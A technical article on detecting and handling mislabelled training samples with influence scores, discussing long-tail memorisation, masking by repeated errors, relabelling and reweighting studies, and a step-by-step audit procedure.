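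### Why a lone correct sample can look like an error

Vitaly Feldman gives the best-known explanation of why some correctly labelled samples score high in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, includes many species, which may be photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones, known as the long tail of the distribution, together make up a sizeable share of the data.

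Some of these subpopulations will appear exactly once in a dataset of $n$ samples. The label of such a sample often can't be predicted from the rest of the data, so a model can fit it only by memorising it. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorising the label is useful because more samples of the same kind are likely to turn up later. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising brings almost no benefit. A single sample isn't enough to tell which case applies.

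Feldman calculates what it costs not to memorise. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one sample from it is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

In his basic model, where all labels are correct, each lone sample (the only one from its subpopulation) that the trained model gets wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to the expected error rate. He gives an example with $n = 50{,}000$ samples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the $k$th most common subpopulation is $1/k$ as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the samples are then lone samples, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A model that guesses among ten classes gets nine tenths of the lone samples wrong, which adds about $0.17\times0.9\times0.47$,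 or 7 percentage points, to its error rate. This is a large increase, since the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%.

Even when some labels are wrong, memorising the label of a lone sample still helps a model's accuracy, as long as the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. An accurate model will therefore memorise both wrong and correct labels of lone samples, and both will have high self-influence. A wrong label is easier to recognise when there are many similar samples, because their labels indicate the right answer.

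Suppose that 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong at random and that 500 of the samples are each the only one of their kind. About 10 of those 500 have wrong labels, as do 190 of the other 9,500. If all the lone samples and all the wrong labels score high, a person checking labels has 690 samples to inspect, and 200 of them, or 29%, have wrong labels. Among the lone samples, only 2% have wrong labels, the same share as in the whole dataset, so a high score doesn't help the checker tell which of them are mislabeled.

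### Testing the argument on photographs

Feldman and Zhang tested this account with memorisation scores, which they estimated by training thousands of networks on random subsets. About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these photographs lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas networks should do about as well without them if most were errors or useless oddities. Removing the same number of photographs at random lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang think the random photographs mattered less because most were easy and had many substitutes.

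This result concerns the whole group, so many of the removed photographs could still have had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang looked at photographs with scores close to 1 and found a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

They also searched for training photographs that networks needed to classify a specific test photograph. They counted a pair only if both photographs had the same label, the training photograph had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training raised the chance of a correct prediction on the test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 of the 50,000 test photographs. Of these test photographs, 1,298 depended on just one training photograph, as the long-tail argument predicts.

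In most pairs, the two photographs looked alike. When the influence was above 40 points, they were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series. This reflects how people collected the data more than how rare the subject was. But over 80% of the influences were weaker than that, and most of those pairs were similar photographs from different series.

The same search in CIFAR-100 found 1,015 pairs. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training photographs in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Each memorised photograph helped the model classify a few similar test photographs and hardly helped with the rest.

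Held-out influence can confirm that a rare sample is useful, but only if the held-out data contain something similar. In ImageNet, about 410,000 training photographs had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, but at most 1,641 had a strong link to any test photograph. A high-scoring sample's lack of benefit on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that its label is wrong.

Memorised samples can also help with inputs that don't closely resemble them. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Most were digits, but some came from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, and each kind of Omniglot character appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each character separately before combining the results could handle test sums with two of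 these rare characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks with a strong penalty on large parameters did much worse.

Their theory for linear models also shows why a lone wrong label is dangerous. If the training labels contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and a test input combines $t$ features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about $\sigma^2t$. The model learns each rare feature from only one label, so an error in that label affects every later prediction that uses the feature.

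### When high scorers deserve more weight

Some correct samples score high because they contradict a misleading pattern in the rest of the data. Jung and colleagues study datasets in which an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanies a label. In one set of faces labelled young or old, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. A model can do well on such data by recognising gender. The few young men and old women in the training set are counterexamples to this shortcut, so training should emphasise them.

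These exceptions resemble mislabelled samples because both conflict with what the model has learned from the majority. But Jung and colleagues found that self-influence from fully trained networks detected the exceptions poorly. In each of four datasets, they flagged as many samples as there were exceptions, and usually fewer than 25% of the flagged samples were exceptions. They explain that an exception still shares relevant features with other samples of its class. A seagull photographed in a desert still looks like other seagulls, so they support its label once the network has learned to recognise the bird.

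The exceptions stood out much more when Jung and colleagues calculated self-influence early, after five passes through the data. They also used a loss that favours easy samples, so that the network relied even more on the misleading feature. They did this with three networks, took each network's 100 highest-scoring samples per class, and kept the samples common to all three. They then trained the original model a little further with extra weight on these samples.

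On a set of bird photographs where the background usually matches the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 68.7% to 87.6%. It lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6% on a version of CIFAR-10 without any misleading pattern.

Early checkpoints are useful for finding wrong labels because the network has not yet memorised the errors, but at that stage it may also rely on shortcuts that make correctly labelled exceptions to them look wrong. A user who removed the highest-scoring samples as probable errors could discard the ones that Jung and colleagues would give more weight. However, giving more weight to high-scoring samples will probably increase the effect of any wrong labels among them.

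### Ambiguous labels and sparse data

For some samples, people can't agree whether the label is wrong. When Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence, they found images labelled "3" that looked more like malformed or cursive 8s. If the writer meant a 3, the label is correct, even if most readers would see an 8.

In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) define a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below a chosen threshold. Suppose 99% of bearings with certain measurements pass and 1% fail. With a threshold of 5%, every "fail" label among them counts as wrong, even for bearings that did fail. George and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to predict the most likely class, but they warn that the definition may not suit tasks where rare groups matter.

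They also distinguish regions of the data by whether they contain many or few similar samples and whether those samples' labels agree. The bearing model shows how self-influence behaves in each case. It predicts the mean label of a group of similar samples, and the loss is half the squared error. For a sample with no similar ones, the table uses an assumed prediction of 0.5 when the sample is left out of training and an assumed perfect fit when it is included.

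| Similar samples | Sample left out | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine labelled 0 and one labelled 1 | The 1 | 0.095 |
| Nine labelled 0 and one labelled 1 | A 0 | 0.001 |
| Five labelled 0 and five labelled 1 | Any of the ten | 0.029 |
| Two labelled 0 | Either one | 0 |
| One labelled 0 and one labelled 1 | Either one | 0.375 |
| One sample alone | That sample | 0.125 |

In the groups of ten, the scores are in a sensible order, with the likely error highest and samples from the evenly split group between it and the rest. In the smaller groups, the scores are weak evidence of whether a label is wrong. Two samples that disagree each score about four times as high as the likely error, although one or both may be correct, and two that agree score zero even if both are wrong. A lone sample scores 0.125 whatever its label. George and colleagues likewise expect detectors to fail where samples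 are few and their labels are mixed, unless the user can make further assumptions.

Most detectors also flag samples from small classes too often, because fewer other samples support their labels, even though losing these samples harms the model most. George and colleagues describe ranking samples within each class or rescaling scores to make classes comparable. This stops small classes from filling the top of the list, but it doesn't separate wrong labels from unusual correct ones within a class.

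They also discuss adding altered copies of training samples, such as shifted or rotated photographs. The copies should make a rare sample easier to predict but leave an ambiguous one as uncertain as before. However, each copy keeps the recorded label, so copying a rare sample supports a wrong label as much as a correct one.

### How repeated errors hide each other

The five bearings have labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the 1 is a clerk's mistake with a self-influence of 0.18. Now suppose that the clerk entered the wrong record twice. The mean of the six labels is 1/3, and it falls to 0.2 if one of the wrong records is left out. The self-influence of each wrong record is therefore

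$$\tfrac12(1-0.2)^2-\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac13\right)^2=0.320-0.222=0.098.$$

Leaving out any one correct record raises the prediction from 1/3 to 0.4, which gives that record a self-influence of 0.024. Each of the two copies of the wrong record scores only four times as high as a correct record, whereas a single wrong record scored 16 times as high. The next table continues the series, keeping four correct records in every case. The held-out bearing passed, and its correct label is 0.

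| Copies of the wrong record | Self-influence, wrong record | Self-influence, correct record | Held-out influence, wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.011 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.024 | −0.036 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.033 | −0.036 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.038 | −0.033 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.041 | −0.029 |

With four copies, self-influence doesn't distinguish wrong records from correct ones, and with five it ranks the correct records as more suspect. Held-out influence remains negative for the wrong records because the held-out label is independent evidence.

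In a more flexible model, even held-out influence can miss a repeated error. Suppose two wrong records come from the same batch and the model can use the batch number. It can then predict 1 for this batch and 0 for all the others. After training without one of the wrong records, it still predicts 1 for the batch because of the other. Self-influence is zero, and so is the held-out influence on a passing bearing from the same batch. If the model trains without either record, its prediction for the batch falls to 0. The loss on each wrong record then rises from 0 to 0.5, and the held-out loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Leaving out one record at a time therefore misses the harm that the two do together. Testing every pair is not practical, since a dataset of 50,000 samples has about 1.25 billion pairs.

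Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found this kind of masking in a real network. Their version of CIFAR-10 contained 20 harmful training images that together caused the network to make a particular mistake. Influence functions ranked only two of the 20 among the 190 most influential images. They then retrained the network 39 times, leaving out a different image each time. For many of the harmful images, the leave-one-out effect was nearly as small as for correct ones.

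Lin and colleagues measured the effect on inputs where the network made the mistake, so self-influence might have done better. They also retrained only one model per image, so chance may have affected the results. But redundancy is the more likely explanation, because in a similar experiment with 50 harmful images, the mistake persisted even when a random half of the training data was missing.

One method trains models on random subsets containing between 20% and 80% of the data. In the smaller subsets, most of the harmful images are absent, so adding one can change the prediction. With about 2,500 models, the method found 59% of the 20 harmful images on average, and 95% of the images it flagged were harmful.

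Near-copies of a sample can lower its self-influence, as exact copies can. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. One thousand records were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, with at most one word or word fragment changed in the answer. Average self-influence was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for the near-duplicates. The models still reproduced the near-duplicates' answers more accurately, so the lower scores didn't mean that the models had learned less from them. Leave-one-out would probably give the near-duplicates even lower scores, because it always keeps the other four versions in the training data, while a random half lacks all four about one time in 16.

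Meeus and colleagues detect groups of near-duplicates by dividing the largest influence on a sample by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for near-duplicates. They also calculated it for 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Among the photographs with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, while a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A ratio close to 1 helps a checker find samples to examine together, but it doesn't show that a label is wrong. The drawback is that the ratio requires calculating the influence of every training sample on every other.

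Removing near-duplicates beforehand helps only if the search finds them. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found near-duplicate texts among the low-scoring samples of a web dataset that had already been deduplicated. Systematic errors can also affect samples that are not near-duplicates. If labels are assigned by automatic rules, a faulty rule gives the same kind of wrong label to every sample it matches, and the model may learn the mistake as a pattern.

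### Errors that people actually make

Human mistakes often follow patterns too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes annotation errors as structured and predictable, and points out that methods for handling them often assume random flips. The evidence is mixed on whether human errors do more damage than artificial ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) cites findings that models perform substantially worse with human errors, while Bejan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which artificial errors harmed networks much more than real ones.

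Bejan and colleagues compared how self-influence ranks the two kinds of error in Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, and estimated self-influence with Arnoldi iteration. For natural errors, they used 205 randomly chosen samples that human experts had already judged to be correct, debatable or wrong. They counted the debatable samples as correct and divided the ranking into fifths. None of the wrong labels were in the top fifth, and most were in the lowest and middle fifths.

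To plant errors, the researchers chose 10% of the dataset at random and shuffled the answers so that every chosen sample received a different one. With scores from the last layers, 94% of these errors fell in the top 30% of the ranking, compared with 84% for scores from the first layers.

The contrast between 0% and 94% is somewhat misleading because the cut-offs differ. Only 29% of the planted errors were in the top 20% of the ranking, where a random ranking would have put 20%. Since 10% of all samples had planted errors, about one in seven samples in the top 20% had one, compared with nearly two in three in the next 10%. Someone checking from the top would have had to go through about 55,000 samples before reaching the band with most of the planted errors. Bejan and colleagues suggest that other unusual samples, already in the dataset, ranked highest.

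The sample also has too few natural errors to show with much confidence that self-influence ranks them lower than chance would. About 16% of all annotations in Natural Questions are wrong, which would be 33 of the 205 samples, but some of these may have a wrong input text instead of a wrong label. If only ten samples had wrong labels, a random ranking would leave all ten out of the top 20% about 11% of the time. With 20 wrong labels, the chance would be about 1%. The result is much stronger evidence that self-influence was not a good detector here. If it normally placed half of the wrong labels in the top 20%, the chance of finding none of ten there would be about one in 1,000.

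One possible explanation is that many of the natural errors were easy to predict. A large share of the questions have no answer in the text, so "no answer" is a common correct label. An annotator who overlooks an answer will also record "no answer", and the model may well predict that label even without training on that sample. A shuffled answer usually has nothing to do with the question, so the model has to memorise it. Counting debatable samples as correct may also have removed some errors from the comparison.

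Newer tests on human errors have had better results. Li and colleagues found that self-influence did clearly better than chance on CIFAR-10N, and Min and colleagues used held-out influence to find natural errors in preference data. These tests used other datasets and methods, so they don't contradict the result for Natural Questions. They suggest that how well a score finds human errors depends heavily on the task and on the kinds of mistakes annotators made.

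A fairer comparison would use the same samples and the same error rate for human mistakes and random errors. This is possible with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have both their original labels and a second set from human annotators, of which 17% and 40% respectively are wrong. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) starts with the original labels and inserts randomly chosen human mistakes until it reaches a given error rate. Researchers can then insert the same number of random errors in another copy of the dataset, so that any difference in detection comes from the kind of error and not the number of errors.

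## Deciding what to inspect, correct, remove or keep

A ranking gives an order for checking labels. What to do with the top-ranked samples depends on how many have wrong labels, which depends on both the score and the dataset's error rate.

Suppose that 10% of 50,000 labels are wrong and that the top 20% of the ranking contains 80% of the errors, as in the better tests with planted errors. A person who inspects those 10,000 samples finds 4,000 errors, so 40% of the inspected labels are wrong. If only 1% of all labels are wrong and recall is the same, the top 10,000 contain 400 errors, or 4%. In general, the share of inspected labels that are wrong, known as precision, is

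$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{error rate}}{\text{share inspected}}.$$

| | 10% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the top 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Correct labels in the top 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| Labels inspected per error found | 2.5 | 25 |
| Error rate of the other 40,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Either way, inspecting the top-ranked labels finds four times as many errors as inspecting the same number at random. Removing the top 10,000 samples without inspecting them discards 1.5 correct labels for each wrong one at a 10% error rate. At 1%, it discards 24, and many of these may be rare samples with no substitute in the training data. Removing fewer samples could still work at a low error rate. If the top 500 samples contained 250 of the 500 errors, half of the removed labels would be wrong. Recall for the top 20% doesn't show whether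 the errors are concentrated near the top of the ranking like this.

### Correcting labels by hand or by rule

Having a person correct wrong labels keeps the samples and gives the model the right labels, but people also make mistakes. Suppose a checker fixes every wrong label in the top 10,000 but also spoils 5% of the correct ones. If 10% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, the checker fixes 4,000 and spoils 300. If 1% are wrong, the checker fixes 400 and spoils 480, which makes the dataset worse. Requiring a second person to agree before any change would reduce the 480 spoiled labels to about 24, if the two people's mistakes were independent.

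Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, use a rule instead of a person to decide which labels to change. They estimate each training sample's influence on the loss on clean held-out data, and change the label of every sample whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. With two classes, the rule switches the label to the other class. With more classes, it spreads weights over the other classes so that the sample's loss changes from $-\ln q$ to $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the recorded label. Training on the new loss lowers $q$ but does not identify the correct class.

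Kong and colleagues prove that, under the influence-function approximation, relabelling harmful samples lowers the held-out loss more than removing them. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the sample's original loss. Removing the sample takes $g_i$ out of the total gradient. Relabelling also adds the gradient of the new loss, which is $-\frac{q}{1-q}g_i$. The total change is then

$$-g_i-\frac{q}{1-q}g_i=-\frac{1}{1-q}g_i,$$

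which is $1/(1-q)$ times the change from removal. The predicted benefit is 2.5 times as large when $q=0.6$ and 100 times as large when $q=0.99$. But the approximation assumes small changes, so it is least trustworthy when the factor is large. The proof also assumes that each sample affects the held-out loss independently. It doesn't require the recorded label to be wrong, so the rule can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

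Their experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s shows how much the threshold matters. They trained logistic regression on 11,684 images with different shares of the labels flipped. The table gives the test loss, with the number of relabelled images in brackets.

| Labels flipped | No relabelling | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.024 (6) | 0.021 (71) | 0.090 (530) |
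| 20% | 0.257 | 0.044 (1,439) | 0.032 (1,721) | 0.039 (1,804) |
| 80% | 1.598 | 0.101 (6,140) | 0.047 (6,545) | 0.041 (6,589) |

When many labels were wrong, relabelling helped greatly at every threshold. On the original data, relabelling 530 images nearly quadrupled the held-out loss, while relabelling 71 lowered it slightly, even though almost all the original labels were correct. A fall in held-out loss therefore doesn't prove that the changed labels were wrong.

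The method depends heavily on clean held-out data. With 40% of the labels flipped, the test loss was 0.52 without relabelling. Relabelling lowered it to 0.34 with 100 held-out images and to 0.08 with 1,000. The model also has to be accurate enough for its influence estimates to be reliable. On CIFAR-10 without added label errors, relabelling lowered the test loss of a six-layer convolutional network from 0.77 to 0.61, whereas removing the harmful samples raised it to 0.79. For LeNet, a simpler network that classified the photographs poorly, relabelling raised the loss from 1.16 to 1.26.

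### Removing samples or choosing among score bands

Removing samples requires no new labels or manual review, but it does require a cut-off. The choice of cut-off hardly mattered on the version of CIFAR-10N with 9% wrong labels. Yang and colleagues used held-out influence, averaged over five slightly altered copies of the network, to choose which samples to remove, and tried cut-offs between 2.5% and 10% of the samples. Accuracy after retraining was between 92.3% and 92.5% at every cut-off, compared with 91.6% without removal.

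The cut-off mattered much more in the experiments of Bejan and colleagues, who filtered language datasets by self-influence. They also tested a schedule that keeps all the data and decides during training which parts to use. It works as follows:

1. Sort the samples by self-influence and divide them into equal bands, for example ten.
2. Choose a band at random, with probabilities that change during training, and train on a batch from it.
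3. Measure a reward. One version uses the relative fall in the loss, and another uses the similarity in direction between the batch's gradient and a gradient from held-out data.
4. Raise the probability of bands that give high rewards, while leaving every band some chance of selection.

The next table compares training on all the data with removing the highest-scoring samples and with using the schedule. The Paracrawl figures are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. The question-answering figures are exact-match scores, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. TriviaQA is a carefully made set of quiz questions.

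| Training data | Test data | All data | After removal | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | News translations | 21.36 | 30.45 (90% removed) | 31.38 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59.05 | 58.49 (10% removed) | 59.72 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 78.08 | 77.49 (2% removed) | 78.13 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 16.06 | 18.96 (5% removed) | Not tested |

Paracrawl is so noisy that removing nine tenths of it greatly improved the translations. The schedule reached a similar solution by itself and soon almost stopped using the 92% of samples with the highest scores. It needed time to learn this, so the fixed filter was still ahead after 10,000 training steps, at 26.8 against 24.1, but the schedule later overtook it. The schedule reached 31.38 with 25 bands but only 27.48 with five, probably because each of the five bands mixed good translations with bad ones.

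The differences on Natural Questions are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Bejan and colleagues compared two models trained with different seeds, data orders and batch sizes, and found that on 8.6% of the test questions one model was right and the other was wrong. With about 7,800 questions, this implies a standard error of about 0.33 points for the difference between two models. Filtering lowered the score by 0.56 points and the schedule raised it by 0.67, so both differences are at most about two standard errors.

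To test whether the schedule helped simply by varying the order of the data, Bejan and colleagues formed bands using simpler measures of difficulty, such as text length or word rarity. None of these clearly improved the results on Natural Questions, so self-influence seems to have contributed to the schedule's improvement.

### Why removal can help more on different test data

Removing 10% of the Natural Questions training data lowered a model's score by 0.56 points on test questions from the same source but raised it by 1.46 points on TriviaQA. Bejan and colleagues suggest that test data from the same source contain the same systematic errors as the training data, so a model that learns these errors scores higher by repeating them.

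Suppose annotators miss the answer in 10% of texts and label those texts "no answer" in both the training and test sets. If a model can learn which texts the annotators get wrong, it scores 100% by copying every mistake, while a model that always finds the right answer scores 90%. Copying the annotators' habits no longer raises the score on a test set made in another way.

The removed samples may also have included correct but unusual questions. Similar questions would recur in test data from the same source but might never appear in TriviaQA, so removing them would produce the same pattern even if no labels were wrong.

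The other results are inconclusive. Bejan and colleagues tested Paracrawl only on news translations, so the large gain there may come from the amount of noise. Filtering raised the accuracy of a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments by 0.54 points on comments from the same source and by 0.14 on comments from elsewhere, the opposite of the expected pattern.

### Lower weights and rewritten answers

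A developer can reduce a sample's effect on training without removing it by multiplying its gradient by a small weight. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, used this in pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of web text before being adapted to a task. The training targets are words hidden from the model, so high self-influence suggests garbled or unusual text rather than an annotator's mistake.

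They first tried removal. They trained a multilingual model, mT5-base, on random web text, used it to score a larger collection and trained a new model on the texts with the lowest self-influence. When they fine-tuned the new model on English questions and tested it in ten languages, its score rose from 72.3 to 73.4. A model trained without the texts with low self-influence reached only 70.2.

This requires two full pretraining runs, so they also developed a method that sets the weights during a single run. It divides each batch into groups of 128 texts and computes one self-influence score $s_j$ for each group, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch. The weight of group $j$ is

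$$w_j=\frac{e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_k}}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for the first 100,000 of a million steps and −1 afterwards. If two groups have scores of 1 and −1, the higher-scoring group has a weight of 0.88 at first and 0.12 later. The idea is that high scores indicate useful new information early in training and noise later. Each text shares its weight with 127 others, so the method can't single out individual bad samples.

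Reweighting raised the score of mT5-base on the same question-answering test from 72.9 to 74.1. It raised the score of mT5-large from 64.2 to 77.8, but much of this gain may reflect a poor baseline, because mT5-large scored lower than mT5-base without reweighting. Training with reweighting took 30% longer.

Shorter runs cast doubt on the noise explanation, because opposite treatments of the supposedly noisy text gave nearly the same gain. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using translated training data. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.8% when high-scoring groups got more weight throughout, and to 79.1% when they got less. The two-stage method reached 79.5%.

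*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also uses held-out influence, in this case to select program code for pretraining a one-billion-parameter model from scratch. It scores a sample by how much the loss on a validation set changes after one training step on that sample. A separate model learns to predict these scores, and its output is used to choose which code to keep. The distribution of scores changes during training, so a selection made at one stage may not suit another.

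Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the effects of deleting training samples, doubling the weight of the same samples, and rewriting their answers while keeping the questions. They fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters and tested whether the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used 300 held-out questions to estimate each training sample's influence on this behaviour, then selected for these changes the 2.5% of samples predicted to encourage it most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most.

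Deleting the selected samples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to decline to respond made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give definite answers had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen samples. The selected answers were not necessarily wrong, and rewriting directly teaches the behaviour that the test measures. Still, the experiment shows that replacing a sample's answer with a better one can be useful even when deleting the sample achieves little, which is a reason to correct suspect samples where possible.

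### A procedure for a real dataset

The following steps assume a dataset of 50,000 samples, but the order is the same for other sizes.

1. Estimate the error rate from a random audit. Choose 400 samples at random and ask someone to check them without seeing the scores. If 40 labels are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 3 points. If four are wrong, the estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. The audit fails if two careful checkers often disagree about which labels are wrong. In that case, the labelling instructions need attention before any score does.

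2. Plant a few errors to test the score. In a copy of the data, change 500 labels in ways that resemble the mistakes from the audit, such as swapping two classes that annotators confuse. Then measure recall for the part of the list that someone has time to inspect. A useless score puts about 100 of the 500 in the top 20%. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the detection rate for planted errors was a good predictor of language models' accuracy after filtering. Their filtering experiments also used planted errors, so a user should look up where the wrong labels from the audit fall in the ranking. If the planted errors are near the top and the natural ones are not, the planted errors were too easy.

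3. Compare the score with ranking by loss. Use the same checkpoint and inspect the same number of samples. If the loss finds as many errors, there is little reason to calculate influence for this purpose. For a network on CIFAR-10, Kong and colleagues needed seven to nine hours to identify harmful samples by influence and 0.6 seconds to identify suspect ones by loss. If both rankings do badly, try an earlier checkpoint.

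4. Repeat over seeds. Compare the top of the list from at least two training runs. If the two top fifths share only about 20% of their samples, as unrelated rankings would, and averaging over more runs doesn't help, the score is not a sound basis for choosing samples.

5. Inspect per class. Myrtakis and colleagues found that self-influence did much worse when only one class had errors, and an overall ranking can hide this. Check the top of each class's list in batches of 100, and sample a few labels from further down in case the errors are not at the very top. The ranking has stopped helping when the share of wrong labels in a batch falls to the rate found in the audit. Another warning sign is a small class that fills the top of the overall list with correct labels. If 400 of a class's 500 samples are in the top 20%, automatic removal would delete most of the class.

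6. Retrain. Train on the original data, on the corrected data and, if removal is an option, on the data without the suspect samples. Add a version with the same number of samples removed at random. If the random version does as well as the filtered one, the ranking did not contribute to the result. Use several seeds for each version. When accuracy varies by 0.3 points between runs, five runs per version still leave a standard error of about 0.2 points in the difference, so a gain of 0.2 points means little.

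7. Judge the models on clean held-out data. People should have checked these labels, and the samples should play no part in training, in calculating influence or in choosing the cut-off. If cleaning improves accuracy on the checked labels but lowers it on unchecked ones from the same source, the unchecked labels probably share the training set's errors. If overall accuracy rises but a rare class gets worse, the cleaning has probably removed or changed correct labels in that class, and someone should review those samples and restore the correct ones.
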